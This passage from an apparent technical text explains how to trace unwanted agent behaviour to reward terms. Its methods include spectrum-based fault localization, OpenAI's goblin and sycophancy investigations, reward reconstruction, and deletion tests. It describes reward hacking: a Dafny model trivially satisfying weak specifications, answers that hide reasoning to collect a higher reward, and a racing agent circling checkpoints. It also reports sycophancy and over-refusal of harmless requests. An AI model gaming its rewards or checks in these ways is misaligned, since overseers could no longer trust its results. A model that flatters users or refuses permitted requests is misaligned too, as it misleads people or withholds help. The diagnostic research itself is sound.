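A designer who cannot do a hundred training runs can start with recordings of the agent. If some episodes show the unwanted behaviour and others do not, the designer can check which parts of the reward code ran mostly in the bad ones. Software engineers have a standard method for this comparison, called spectrum-based fault localization. It needs no retraining and, unlike value decomposition, no predictions from the agent.

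### From lines of code to reward conditions

In ordinary software, a programmer runs a set of tests on a faulty program and records which pieces of code (lines, branches or whole functions) each test runs. This record is the spectrum in the method's name. A formula then gives each piece a suspiciousness score, which is high if the piece runs in many failing tests and few passing ones. The programmer inspects the pieces in order, starting with the highest score. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) reports that software companies rarely use the method, but *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) notes that automatic code repair tools use it widely.

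One of the most popular formulas, Ochiai, takes its name from the author of a 1957 study of where soles live around Japan. Applied to a reward function, it is

$$S(c) = \frac{f_c}{\sqrt{F\,(f_c + p_c)}}$$

where $c$ is a condition in the reward code, $f_c$ is the number of bad episodes in which the condition held at least once, $p_c$ is the number of good episodes in which it did, and $F$ is the total number of bad episodes. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of bad episodes in which the condition held ($f_c/F$), and the share of bad episodes among all those in which it held ($f_c/(f_c+p_c)$). If there are ten bad episodes, a condition that held in one of them and in no good episode scores only 0.32.

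Suppose the racing car is partway through training, and the designer records ten episodes in which it circles and ten in which it finishes. This version of the reward function has separate branches that give the checkpoint bonus for first visits and for repeat visits. It also has a small penalty for driving near a wall.

| Condition | Bad episodes | Good episodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint already visited | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
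| Moving forward | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Near a wall | 4 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Goal reached | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The bonus for repeat visits has the top score, $10/\sqrt{10 \times 11} \approx 0.95$, and is a sensible place for the designer to start. The method works well here because the code already separates repeat visits from first ones. The original racing reward had no such branch. It rewarded every checkpoint under one condition, which would hold in all 20 episodes because a car that finishes also passes four checkpoints. That condition would score 0.71, the same as moving forward. The designer would then have to add the distinction to the log, and would probably do so only after suspecting the checkpoints.

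### Who decides which episodes are bad

The designer has to judge whether each episode is good or bad without using the reward. Circling earns 35 and finishing earns 17, so a designer who treated high returns as good would label the circling episodes good and the finishing episodes bad. "Goal reached" would then score 1 and the repeat-visit branch 0.10, making the only term that rewards what the designer wants look the most suspicious.

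A script can check whether the car crossed the line, but other tasks are harder to judge automatically. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (2024) proposes an automatic way to judge reinforcement learning programs. It describes the problem as understudied and reports that humans still usually do the judging.

The designer also needs both good and bad episodes. A fully trained policy may circle every time, and with no good episodes for comparison, every condition that held throughout would score 1. The designer could use good episodes from an earlier stage of training or another seed, but they come from a different policy. Any difference between the two policies would then affect the scores, even if it were unrelated to the fault.

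In *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning*, the study closest to this use of the method, Morán, Bertolino and colleagues (2023) planted a reward fault in Lunar Lander and in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The agent received −25 whenever the lander's horizontal position, or the pole's angle, was in one narrow range. They divided the possible values into 20 ranges, ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and labelled the half of the episodes with the lower returns as bad. They then ranked the ranges with a variant of Ochiai. Across 30 agents per task, the faulty range ranked near the top. Its neighbours also scored highly, because agents usually pass through them just before or after the faulty one.

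The return could be used to label episodes good or bad because the planted fault was a penalty, so episodes that entered the faulty range tended to have low returns. A bonus that the agent exploits raises the return instead, so the same procedure would put the exploiting episodes in the good half. Morán and colleagues ranked ranges of states, which shows where the agent gets into trouble but not which line of the reward is responsible. No study appears to have used spectrum-based localization to rank the terms or conditions of a reward function, so there are no measurements of how well the procedure in the racing example would work.

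### Ranking a policy's decisions

Researchers have more experience ranking what an agent does than ranking reward conditions. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) studied which of a trained policy's decisions matter for success. They ran the policy many times, replacing its action in randomly selected states with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. The user chooses which runs count as passes, such as those that reach a destination or earn more than a given reward. For each state, they counted passes and failures with the policy's own action and with the default, then ranked the states using four formulas, including Ochiai.

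The ranking was tested with pruned policies, which follow the original policy only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. In CartPole, a pruned policy recovered 90% of the original reward by following the original policy in 31% of states and on 22% of steps. With a random ranking, it needed 65% of states and 69% of steps. In a small grid world, the figures were 49% of states and 76% of steps, compared with 99% and 98% for a random ranking.

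Atari games were harder. In six of the 23 games, no pruned policy reached 90% of the original reward. In 13 of the other 17, the pruned policy had to follow the original on more than 80% of steps to reach that level, so the ranking had found few decisions the agent could do without. Pouget and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the huge number of possible screens, many of which never appeared in the runs they collected.

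A bad policy also doesn't necessarily go wrong at the decisions that matter for success. When Pouget and colleagues compared a strong CartPole policy with a weak one, the two chose the same action 80% of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states. Most of the difference between them was in lower-ranked states, so someone trying to find out why the weak policy failed would have wasted time by starting at the top.

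*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaced the suspiciousness score with an estimate of causal effect, calculated as the expected return when the policy takes its own action in a state minus the expected return when it takes a random one there. In 20 grid worlds with lava to avoid, the two rankings performed about equally well. One likely reason is that Pouget and colleagues changed actions at random, so their counts already reflected the effects of those changes. A designer who only records which reward conditions held in ordinary episodes, without changing anything, has much weaker grounds for treating a high-scoring condition as a cause.

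### Ranking the actions of language model agents

The same method can help explain why a team of language model agents failed at a task. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) run the failed task another 20 times, use a language model to reduce each log to a list of actions and their results, and score each action by the runs in which it occurs. They tested this on 184 failures in which human experts had identified the decisive mistake. Plain Ochiai ranked that mistake first in 21.7% of cases, compared with 14.4% for random choice and at most 13.5% for GPT-4o when it read the logs without the correct answer to the task. A formula designed for such teams, which also accounts for how active each agent is and how often it repeats an action, reached 29.4%.

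An older formula, Tarantula, was right 2.2% of the time. Ties probably explain most of the gap, because Tarantula gives the maximum score to every action that occurs only in failing runs, however few those runs are, and a tie for first place counted as a miss in the test.

In October 2026 the same group applied Ochiai to a problem more like reward repair. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillMorph, a system that revises agents' skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent consults during a task. Like a reward function, it affects the result only through what the agent does, so SkillMorph scores the agent's actions first. A language model then traces the ten most suspicious actions to the passages that may have prompted them and rewrites those passages. The cycle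 runs three to five times, with three attempts at each task per cycle.

Agents often make a mistake, notice it and still complete the task. Ordinary spectrum-based localization would treat such a run as evidence that every action in it was sound, including the mistake. This would make the mistaken action look less suspect, even though it causes other runs to fail. SkillMorph has a language model examine the steps just before and after each action in a successful run. If the action introduced an error, the run counts as a failing case for that action.

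The racing example has one episode of this kind, in which the car revisited a checkpoint before finishing. If the designer judges the detour an error, 11 runs contain evidence of failure, and the repeat-visit branch held in all of them and in no clean run. Its score rises from 0.95 to 1, while the score for "moving forward" falls from 0.71 to 0.67. The rule suits reward debugging because a car that takes one extra lap has probably started to learn the same bad habit as a car that never stops.

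SkillMorph also compares each cycle with the one before. If an action occurred in $N_{i-1}$ failing runs of a task before a revision and $N_i$ after it, SkillMorph multiplies the new count by

$$\frac{2(N_i+1)}{N_i+N_{i-1}+2}.$$

A fall from three runs to one gives a weight of 0.67, which moves the action down the list on the assumption that the revision is working. A rise gives a weight above 1. With only three attempts per task, though, either change could easily be due to chance.

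On 490 software tasks that SkillMorph had not used when revising the skills, its revisions raised the share of successful attempts from 75.4% to 92.2% and the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts from 68.0% to 88.4%. The best of four competing systems reached 89.4% and 84.9% on these measures. When Ge and colleagues removed the step that traces actions to passages, SkillMorph's figures fell to 87.4% and 82.2%, so finding the right text to edit helped. They did not test a version without the Ochiai ranking, so the ranking's own contribution is unknown.

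### Why a high score is not proof of blame

In the racing reward, the forward bonus contributes as much to the circling as the checkpoint bonus does. But "moving forward" scores only 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the repeat-visit branch, because the car also moves forward in good episodes. Any condition that holds in every episode scores $\sqrt{F/(F+P)}$, where $F$ is the number of bad episodes and $P$ the number of good ones. This score depends only on how many episodes of each kind the designer collected. With 18 bad episodes and two good ones, it would be 0.95. The time penalty applies at every step, so it always has the same score as the forward bonus, even though it discourages circling.

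Counting how often a condition holds would not separate the two. A circling car takes 100 forward steps and a finishing car about 20, so the designer might add the condition "more than 50 forward steps", which would score 1. But "more than 50 time penalties" would hold in the same episodes and also score 1, because circling episodes are longer and anything that accumulates with time is higher in them.

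The score also does not depend on the reward a condition gives. Suppose the designer had already noticed the problem and changed the repeat-visit branch to subtract a point, but the forward bonus was still large enough to keep the car circling. The branch would run in the same episodes and still score 0.95, so the ranking would list the designer's partial fix as the most likely cause.

A term can even cause a behaviour without its condition ever holding. The penalty for falling taught the bipedal walker to stand still, but it would score 0 in the episodes where the walker did so, because a robot standing still does not fall. The method is particularly unsuitable for penalties that work by deterrence, because they appear less often in the record the better they work.

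In *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) criticise spectrum-based methods in general for measuring association when the programmer wants to know the cause. One case they consider hard for these methods is a failure that any of several faults could cause alone, as with the two bonuses here. They propose scoring a piece of code by its responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of pieces, including that one, that a programmer must change together to alter the outcome. A set doesn't count if it contains a piece that makes no difference.

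If the only allowed change is deletion, the checkpoint and forward bonuses in the original racing reward each have a responsibility of ½, since the designer has to delete both. The goal bonus and the time penalty have a responsibility of 0. These values match the analysis of the returns much better than the Ochiai scores do. The tool SoftRex estimates responsibility by changing a program and rerunning its tests. On a collection of real Java bugs, it ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than leading earlier tools that also work by changing the code. For a reward function, each change would require new training runs.

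Spectrum scores can still help decide which changes to try first. DDMIN-LOC, for example, combines them with delta debugging.

### What happened with real software faults

Most studies of fault localization use artificial faults, such as a plus sign that a tool has changed to a minus. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) checked whether the results of such studies apply to mistakes that programmers actually make. They took ten published claims that one technique is better than another and tested them on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones in the same Java programs. On the artificial faults, seven claims held up statistically, though most of the differences were tiny. On the real faults, four of the ten results were reversed and the other six differences were not significant.

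The largest reversals involved techniques that change the code and rerun the tests. A tool can often undo an artificial fault with a single small change, such as turning the minus back into a plus, which makes the faulty line easy to identify. Such a change could undo almost none of the real faults. The −25 that Morán and colleagues planted is also artificial, and resetting one number repairs it. Their result shows that the method can find such a fault, but it is poor evidence about which method would best find a real mistake in a reward. The same caution applies to the faults planned for the EvalXRL benchmark.

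On real faults, Ochiai placed the first faulty statement about 4% of the way down its list on average, compared with 5% on artificial faults. There were no significant differences between the spectrum-based formulas, so a designer has little reason to spend time choosing between Ochiai and the other formulas, provided the ranking has few ties.

Results were much worse when the programmer needed to find every faulty statement. Even with the best formula for this, the last faulty statement was on average 19% of the way down the list. Many reward faults also require finding every faulty condition, as with the two bonuses in the racing example. In a program with 10,000 statements, a list that puts the fault in the first 4% saves a lot of reading. A reward function with a dozen conditions is short enough to read in full, so ranking them would mainly save training runs.

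### Code that is not there

A condition missing from the reward function never runs in any episode, so it has no score. Missing code is a common problem in software, where 30% of real fixes only add code. Pearson and colleagues counted a technique as successful if it pointed to any place where the missing code could go. An extended version of the study, *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), gives the example of a function that updates a stored value without first checking whether it should. The line that performs the update can still be scored.

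Some reward faults leave a similar trace. When the Humanoid robot's upright bonus lacked a working height test, the line of code that added the bonus could still be inspected. But that line ran at every step of every episode, so it would have scored no higher than any other term that is always active.

A missing term, such as political cost in the pandemic simulation, is harder to find this way. In ordinary code, a missing check belongs just before a particular line, so a high score nearby helps locate it. But the terms of a reward can be added in any order, so a missing term could go on any line, and the position of the most suspicious line gives no clue to what the designer left out.

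## Tracing a language model's habit to one reward signal

Companies that train chatbots combine many more sources of reward than a robot's four-term reward does, and some of these sources have no readable terms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of weighted reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A signal can be a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human comparisons of responses to give each response a single number. A reward model's code contains no condition for a designer to inspect, so when the chatbot picks up an odd habit, the designer has to start by finding out which signal gives that habit higher scores.

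### Where the goblins came from

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No benchmark score fell, so nothing pointed to a particular change in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause.

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

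A word is easy to count, but the starting date of a vaguer habit can depend on how much of the behaviour the investigator requires. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates six habits in models whose responses were graded against written criteria. In training on health questions, a habit of tone began at step 68, one of vocabulary at step 91, and self-praise only at step 460. Changing the threshold moved five of the six dates by fewer than 50 steps, but the date for the sixth, a formatting habit, ranged from step 301 to step 443. Such dates are useful because a training change made after a habit began cannot have started it.

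OpenAI next looked at where the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those in the rest of ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

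Like spectrum-based ranking, this comparison finds an association but doesn't establish a cause. Nerdy had its own instructions as well as its own reward. The instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to produce the goblin mentions without training. However, OpenAI suspected the training because the habit had grown from one release to the next.

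OpenAI's most informative step was to compare the reward scores of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses to the same task that contained neither. The responses came from reinforcement learning, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with the comparison. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score the responses with creatures higher. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in scores or the results for other signals.

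Comparing responses to the same task controls for differences between tasks. A request for a fantasy story tends to elicit both goblins and lively writing, so a comparison across tasks could make the signal appear to reward goblins when it only gives stories higher scores. Comparing within a task also matches how many models are trained, since common training methods reinforce a response for scoring above other responses to the same prompt. It requires only stored responses and their scores, not a new training run.

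A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal may have been rewarding those instead. The check that Knox and colleagues proposed for driving rewards would help distinguish the two. Here, it would mean replacing the goblin with a plainer image, changing as little else as possible, and scoring the response again. OpenAI does not report doing this.

### How the habit outlived its reward

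The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without those instructions. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. A suspiciousness score calculated only from default-personality responses would have missed the cause, because none of those responses met the condition for the Nerdy reward.

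OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Some of the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning are later used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. Once the reward has made a tic common, the tic gets into these examples, and a model can then learn it without being rewarded for it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

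In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. Since it made the last two changes together, their separate effects are unknown.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex that told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

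GPT-5.5 still had the habit, but its training run began before OpenAI had fixed the training, so this is not evidence against the diagnosis. It does show that withdrawing the Nerdy instructions was not enough. To show that the habit would not have arisen without the reward signal, OpenAI would need to repeat the training without that signal and leave everything else unchanged, and it has reported no such run. There is good evidence that the signal favoured goblins, but it is less clear that removing it alone would have got rid of them, since the fine-tuning examples could have kept the habit going.

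### When several changes combine

OpenAI had faced a harder case a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

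OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, gives several possible causes. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting it.

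Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.6 points, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A designer who adds the changes to the old model one at a time will find all three harmless, while one who removes them from the new model one at a time will blame all three, because removing any one puts the frank answer back in the lead. OpenAI usually tested adjustments independently and then combined them, which could not detect a fault of this kind.

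Withdrawing the update restored the old behaviour, but because this reversed every change together, it could not show which ones had caused the sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of how its reward signals scored sycophantic and frank answers, though it later published one for goblins.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on that test. None of the release checks measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

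Sycophancy may also be harder to isolate than a favourite word. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes attempts to strengthen or weaken a model's habits with an extra shaping term. A larger weight on this term strengthened distinct traits of communication style but slightly reduced performance. For general sycophancy, a larger weight reduced the habit only to roughly its level after supervised fine-tuning. Very large weights lowered accuracy on standard tests without reducing sycophancy any further. The paper suggests that the term had limited effect because the training data contained too little information about sycophancy.

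### Looking inside a learned reward

OpenAI did not explain why its Nerdy signal favoured goblins. If a signal is a neural network, explaining something like this means finding which features of a response raise its score.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made an early attempt in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained networks to predict the reward in simple games, then measured how sensitive each prediction was to different parts of the image. In one grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which they confirmed by deleting the block from an image. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display. Yet an agent trained on the faulty grid-world reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version with two goals, so they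 could not tell from a flaw in a learned reward alone whether it would affect behaviour.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the behaviour instead. Their method needs no access to the original reward, only responses from the language model before and after it was trained on human preferences. It assumes that training made a response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

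$$\pi_E(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_E$ are the models before and after training, $\beta$ sets how strongly training kept the new model close to the old one, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response that became much more common must have had a high reward.

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so Beigi and colleagues avoid it. They train a new network on sets of five responses, one from the trained model and four from the original, to give the trained model's response the highest score. With enough examples, the network's scores approximate the reward, apart from an overall scale and a constant for each prompt. The constant does not change which response to a prompt scores higher.

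The next step splits this score into readable parts. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, describes each response by a small number of active features from a large learned list. The reconstructed reward then becomes a sum

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\omega_i$ is its weight and $c$ is a constant. This has the same form as a hand-written reward, except that someone has to work out what each feature means. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features from the passages that activated them most strongly.

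To find the features behind reward hacking, they collect examples of hacked responses and calculate

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar H_i$ is the average contribution of feature $i$ to the reward of the hacked responses, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution in general, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A feature is suspect if it raises the reward of hacked responses and $H_i$ is above 2. Suppose a feature for needless caveats usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.15, but adds 0.5 in hacked responses. Its index is about 2.7, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness that adds 2.0 in hacked responses and 1.9 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores only 0.2, even though it contributes more reward.

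Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose scores they could check. The rank correlation between the true and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it is the maximum in their results.) When they trained a new model on each reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the original trained model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

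In models that wrote too much, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In models that refused too many requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging. The flagged features would distinguish a hacked response from an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for the original reward and simple rules such as length.

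Like a suspiciousness score, the index measures association. Changing the reward and training further gave stronger evidence. Removing the flagged features from the reward cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 10.8%. Penalizing those features cut these refusals to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 90% of harmful requests. Beigi and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of features at random. They also continued training the faulty model rather than restarting from the original, so the experiment shows that the change can repair the behaviour, but not that the model would have avoided learning it without those features in the reward.

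The method also requires someone to have already noticed the problem, because it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked responses. It reconstructs one combined reward from everything that changed between the two models. In the goblin case, it might have shown that training rewarded creature words, but not which of OpenAI's reward signals was responsible.

### A five-part reward for a search agent

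When every signal is a readable program, a designer can record each one separately from the start. Verma's *What Broke & Why*, which described the run whose reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell, gives a detailed history of that reward. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter language model that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Verma first rewarded only correct answers, and the agent stopped improving before it reached the level of a smaller published system, partly because some versions answered from memory instead of searching. The next reward had five parts, each aimed at one failure.

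| Part | What it measures | Failure it targets | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Overlap with the right answer | Wrong answers | Not tested |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved text | Guessing from memory | Run ended early, out of memory |
| Cost penalty | Number of searches and turns | Excessive searching | Run paused |
| Redundancy penalty | Similarity between searches | Repeated searches | Run not started |
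| Validity penalty | Badly formed search commands | Commands the system cannot read | Not tested |

At first, Verma added the weighted parts of the reward together. The agent learned to collect points for good search behaviour without answering correctly. Around step 1,302, the length of its responses grew out of control and training collapsed. Verma suspected the limit on response length and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the cause was the reward rather than the length limit.

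The repair kept all five parts but made four of them depend on the fifth:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big(w_g g - w_c c - w_r r - w_a a\big), \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

Here $F$ is the correctness score from 0 to 1, $g$ is grounding, and $c$, $r$ and $a$ are the penalties for cost, redundancy and invalid actions. The multiplier $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a correct one. If the bracket is worth 0.5, a wrong answer earned 0.5 and a correct one 1.5 under the old sum. Under the new formula, they earn 0 and about 1.37, so the agent gets no reward for searching neatly when its answer is wrong.

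When the answer is wrong, the same multiplier also cancels the penalties, however many useless searches the agent made. For agents that navigate websites, Verma recommends always applying the penalties for invalid actions and repeated loops. The agent must also be right some of the time for the formula to work. If almost every answer is wrong, the multiplier stays near zero and the agent learns nothing from the other four parts.

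Verma finished several tests of the reward's overall structure. With correctness alone, the agent made too many searches and training collapsed, which shows that the other four parts helped as a group but not which of them prevented the excess searches. A later run without the multiplier declined but did not collapse, so it was milder than the original failure. Verma had not finished most of the tests that would match each part to its own failure, and describes the matching as a design hypothesis.

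Verma advises storing the value of every part of the reward for every response, together with the version of the reward code. A total of 0.50 can come from correct answers or from tidy searches that end in wrong answers, and only the separate values distinguish the two. The weights alone do not reliably show which part dominates the total, because a part with a small weight can still dominate if its value varies widely.

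### When the fault is in the task

A reward can be simple, readable and correctly programmed and still be wrong for particular tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification of what it must do and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. The model earned 1 if the proof succeeded, 0.1 if the program could be built but not verified, and nothing otherwise. It also earned nothing if it altered the specification or switched off the verifier.

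On 265 tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the stored answers to five of these tasks and found that many were very short. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another was to calculate the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called that function.

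In both cases, the verifier correctly confirmed that the program met its specification, and the cheating check correctly found nothing altered. Deleting or reweighting parts of the reward would not have located the fault, because the same condition was sound for some tasks and useless for others. The designer has to search the tasks instead, and unusually short answers that earn full reward are a good place to start.

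Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a wider collection, 1,149 passed. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward on held-out examples peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Removing easy exploits would be expected to lower the reward, but the new run also included other kinds of task and used a different answer format. Tan had inspected only five tasks closely, so the share of the original 0.581 reward that came from bad specifications is unknown.

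The filtering also made learning harder. Tan's training method, group relative policy optimization, samples $K$ answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers succeed or all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. When each has probability $p$ of success, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

The chance that eight answers include both a success and a failure is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. Removing the weak specifications made the reward a better measure of programming ability, but it also took away many easy successes and left the model with less to learn from.

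In a later run, Tan let the model see the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts, and it solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks. The retries probably explain little of the improvement, because this model was much larger and 97% of the successes in the run's validation logs came on the first attempt. Reward dropped sharply after the filtering, so a designer who judged the filtering by reward alone might have put the faulty tasks back.

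## Removing terms and retraining: deletion tests and delta debugging

Value decomposition and suspiciousness scores describe behaviour that an agent has already learned. To find out what an agent would have learned from a different reward, the designer has to train a new one. In a deletion test, the designer removes one or more terms from the reward, retrains from scratch and checks whether the unwanted behaviour remains. OpenAI reported no such test for the goblins.

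A reward with 12 terms has 4,096 subsets, so the designer needs a way to choose which ones to test. Software engineers use delta debugging for similar choices, and game theorists use the Shapley value to divide credit or blame among the parts of a system. No published study appears to have applied either method to the terms of a reward function. The racing car example below is constructed from these known methods, and the amount of retraining it needs is calculated rather than measured.

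### One term at a time

Suppose for now that training always finds the most rewarding of the four behaviours in the racing example. Deleting terms then has these effects:

| Deleted | Return for finishing | Return for circling | What the car learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 35 | Circling |
| G (goal) | 7 | 35 | Circling |
| K (checkpoints) | 13 | 15 | Circling |
| F (forward steps) | 13 | 15 | Circling |
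| T (time) | 18 | 40 | Circling |
| K and F | 9 | −5 | Finishing |

Deleting K or F alone leaves circling ahead by 15 to 13, so neither term appears to be the cause. A designer who stopped after the four single deletions might conclude that the reward was sound and start looking for a fault in the simulator. The returns do contain a clue, since deleting K or F cuts circling's lead from 18 points to 2, while deleting G or T increases it. Anyone with a recording of each behaviour can calculate these returns without training. Retraining is still necessary because the new agent may learn a behaviour that nobody has recorded.

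Single deletions work better when terms act independently. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a language model to gain administrator rights on Linux systems. The reward function rewarded success and could also include a round bonus, a cost term or both. All four versions started from the same model and trained for 1,000 steps. Success on held-out tasks was 83% with neither extra term, 75% with the round bonus, 87% with the cost term and 79% with both. The round bonus lowered success by 8 points with or without the cost term, so deleting it from either version would show the same effect.

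Deletion tests can also be uncertain. With 100 test runs per version, the 8-point difference in those figures is only about 1.4 standard errors, before allowing for differences between training seeds. The result also depends on when training stops. At their best checkpoints, all four versions succeeded between 87% and 90% of the time, so a designer who stopped training earlier would have had little reason to suspect the round bonus.

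Deleting a term can give a different result from changing its weight or the condition for giving it. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to use tools to judge long answers. The reward function rewarded correct judgments and added a bonus for choosing the right tools, but only when the judgment was correct. Without the bonus, the model avoided the tools, guessed directly and performed worse. Doubling the bonus's weight made no significant difference, so a designer who tested only the weight would have concluded that the term hardly mattered. Giving the bonus even when the judgment was wrong led to reward hacking.

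Deleting reward terms to fix one unwanted behaviour can also create others, which the designer has to watch for. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) trained a model to choose between reasoning before it answers and answering directly. A simple reward for this gives 2 for a correct direct answer and 1 for a correct answer after reasoning. When the researchers removed the parts of their reward that guarded against hacking, leaving only this simple version, the supposedly direct answers became much longer partway through training. The model was apparently reasoning inside them while still receiving the higher reward.

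### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value gives each term a share of the blame by considering every set of other terms it could join. *ReShap* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

For a reward function, $N$ is the set of all $n$ terms, $C$ is a subset of $N$ that does not include term $i$, and $v(C)$ is the result of training on the terms in $C$ alone. In the racing example, $v(C)$ can be 1 if the car circles and 0 if it does not.

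The formula is equivalent to adding the terms in a random order, training after each addition and averaging the change that each term makes. The racing car starts to circle as soon as the reward includes K or F, regardless of G and T. K comes before F in half of all orders, so K and F each receive ½ and the other two receive 0. The formula also gives K ½, because K changes the result when it joins the empty set, {G}, {T} or {G, T}, and the weights for these sets are ¼, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which sum to ½.

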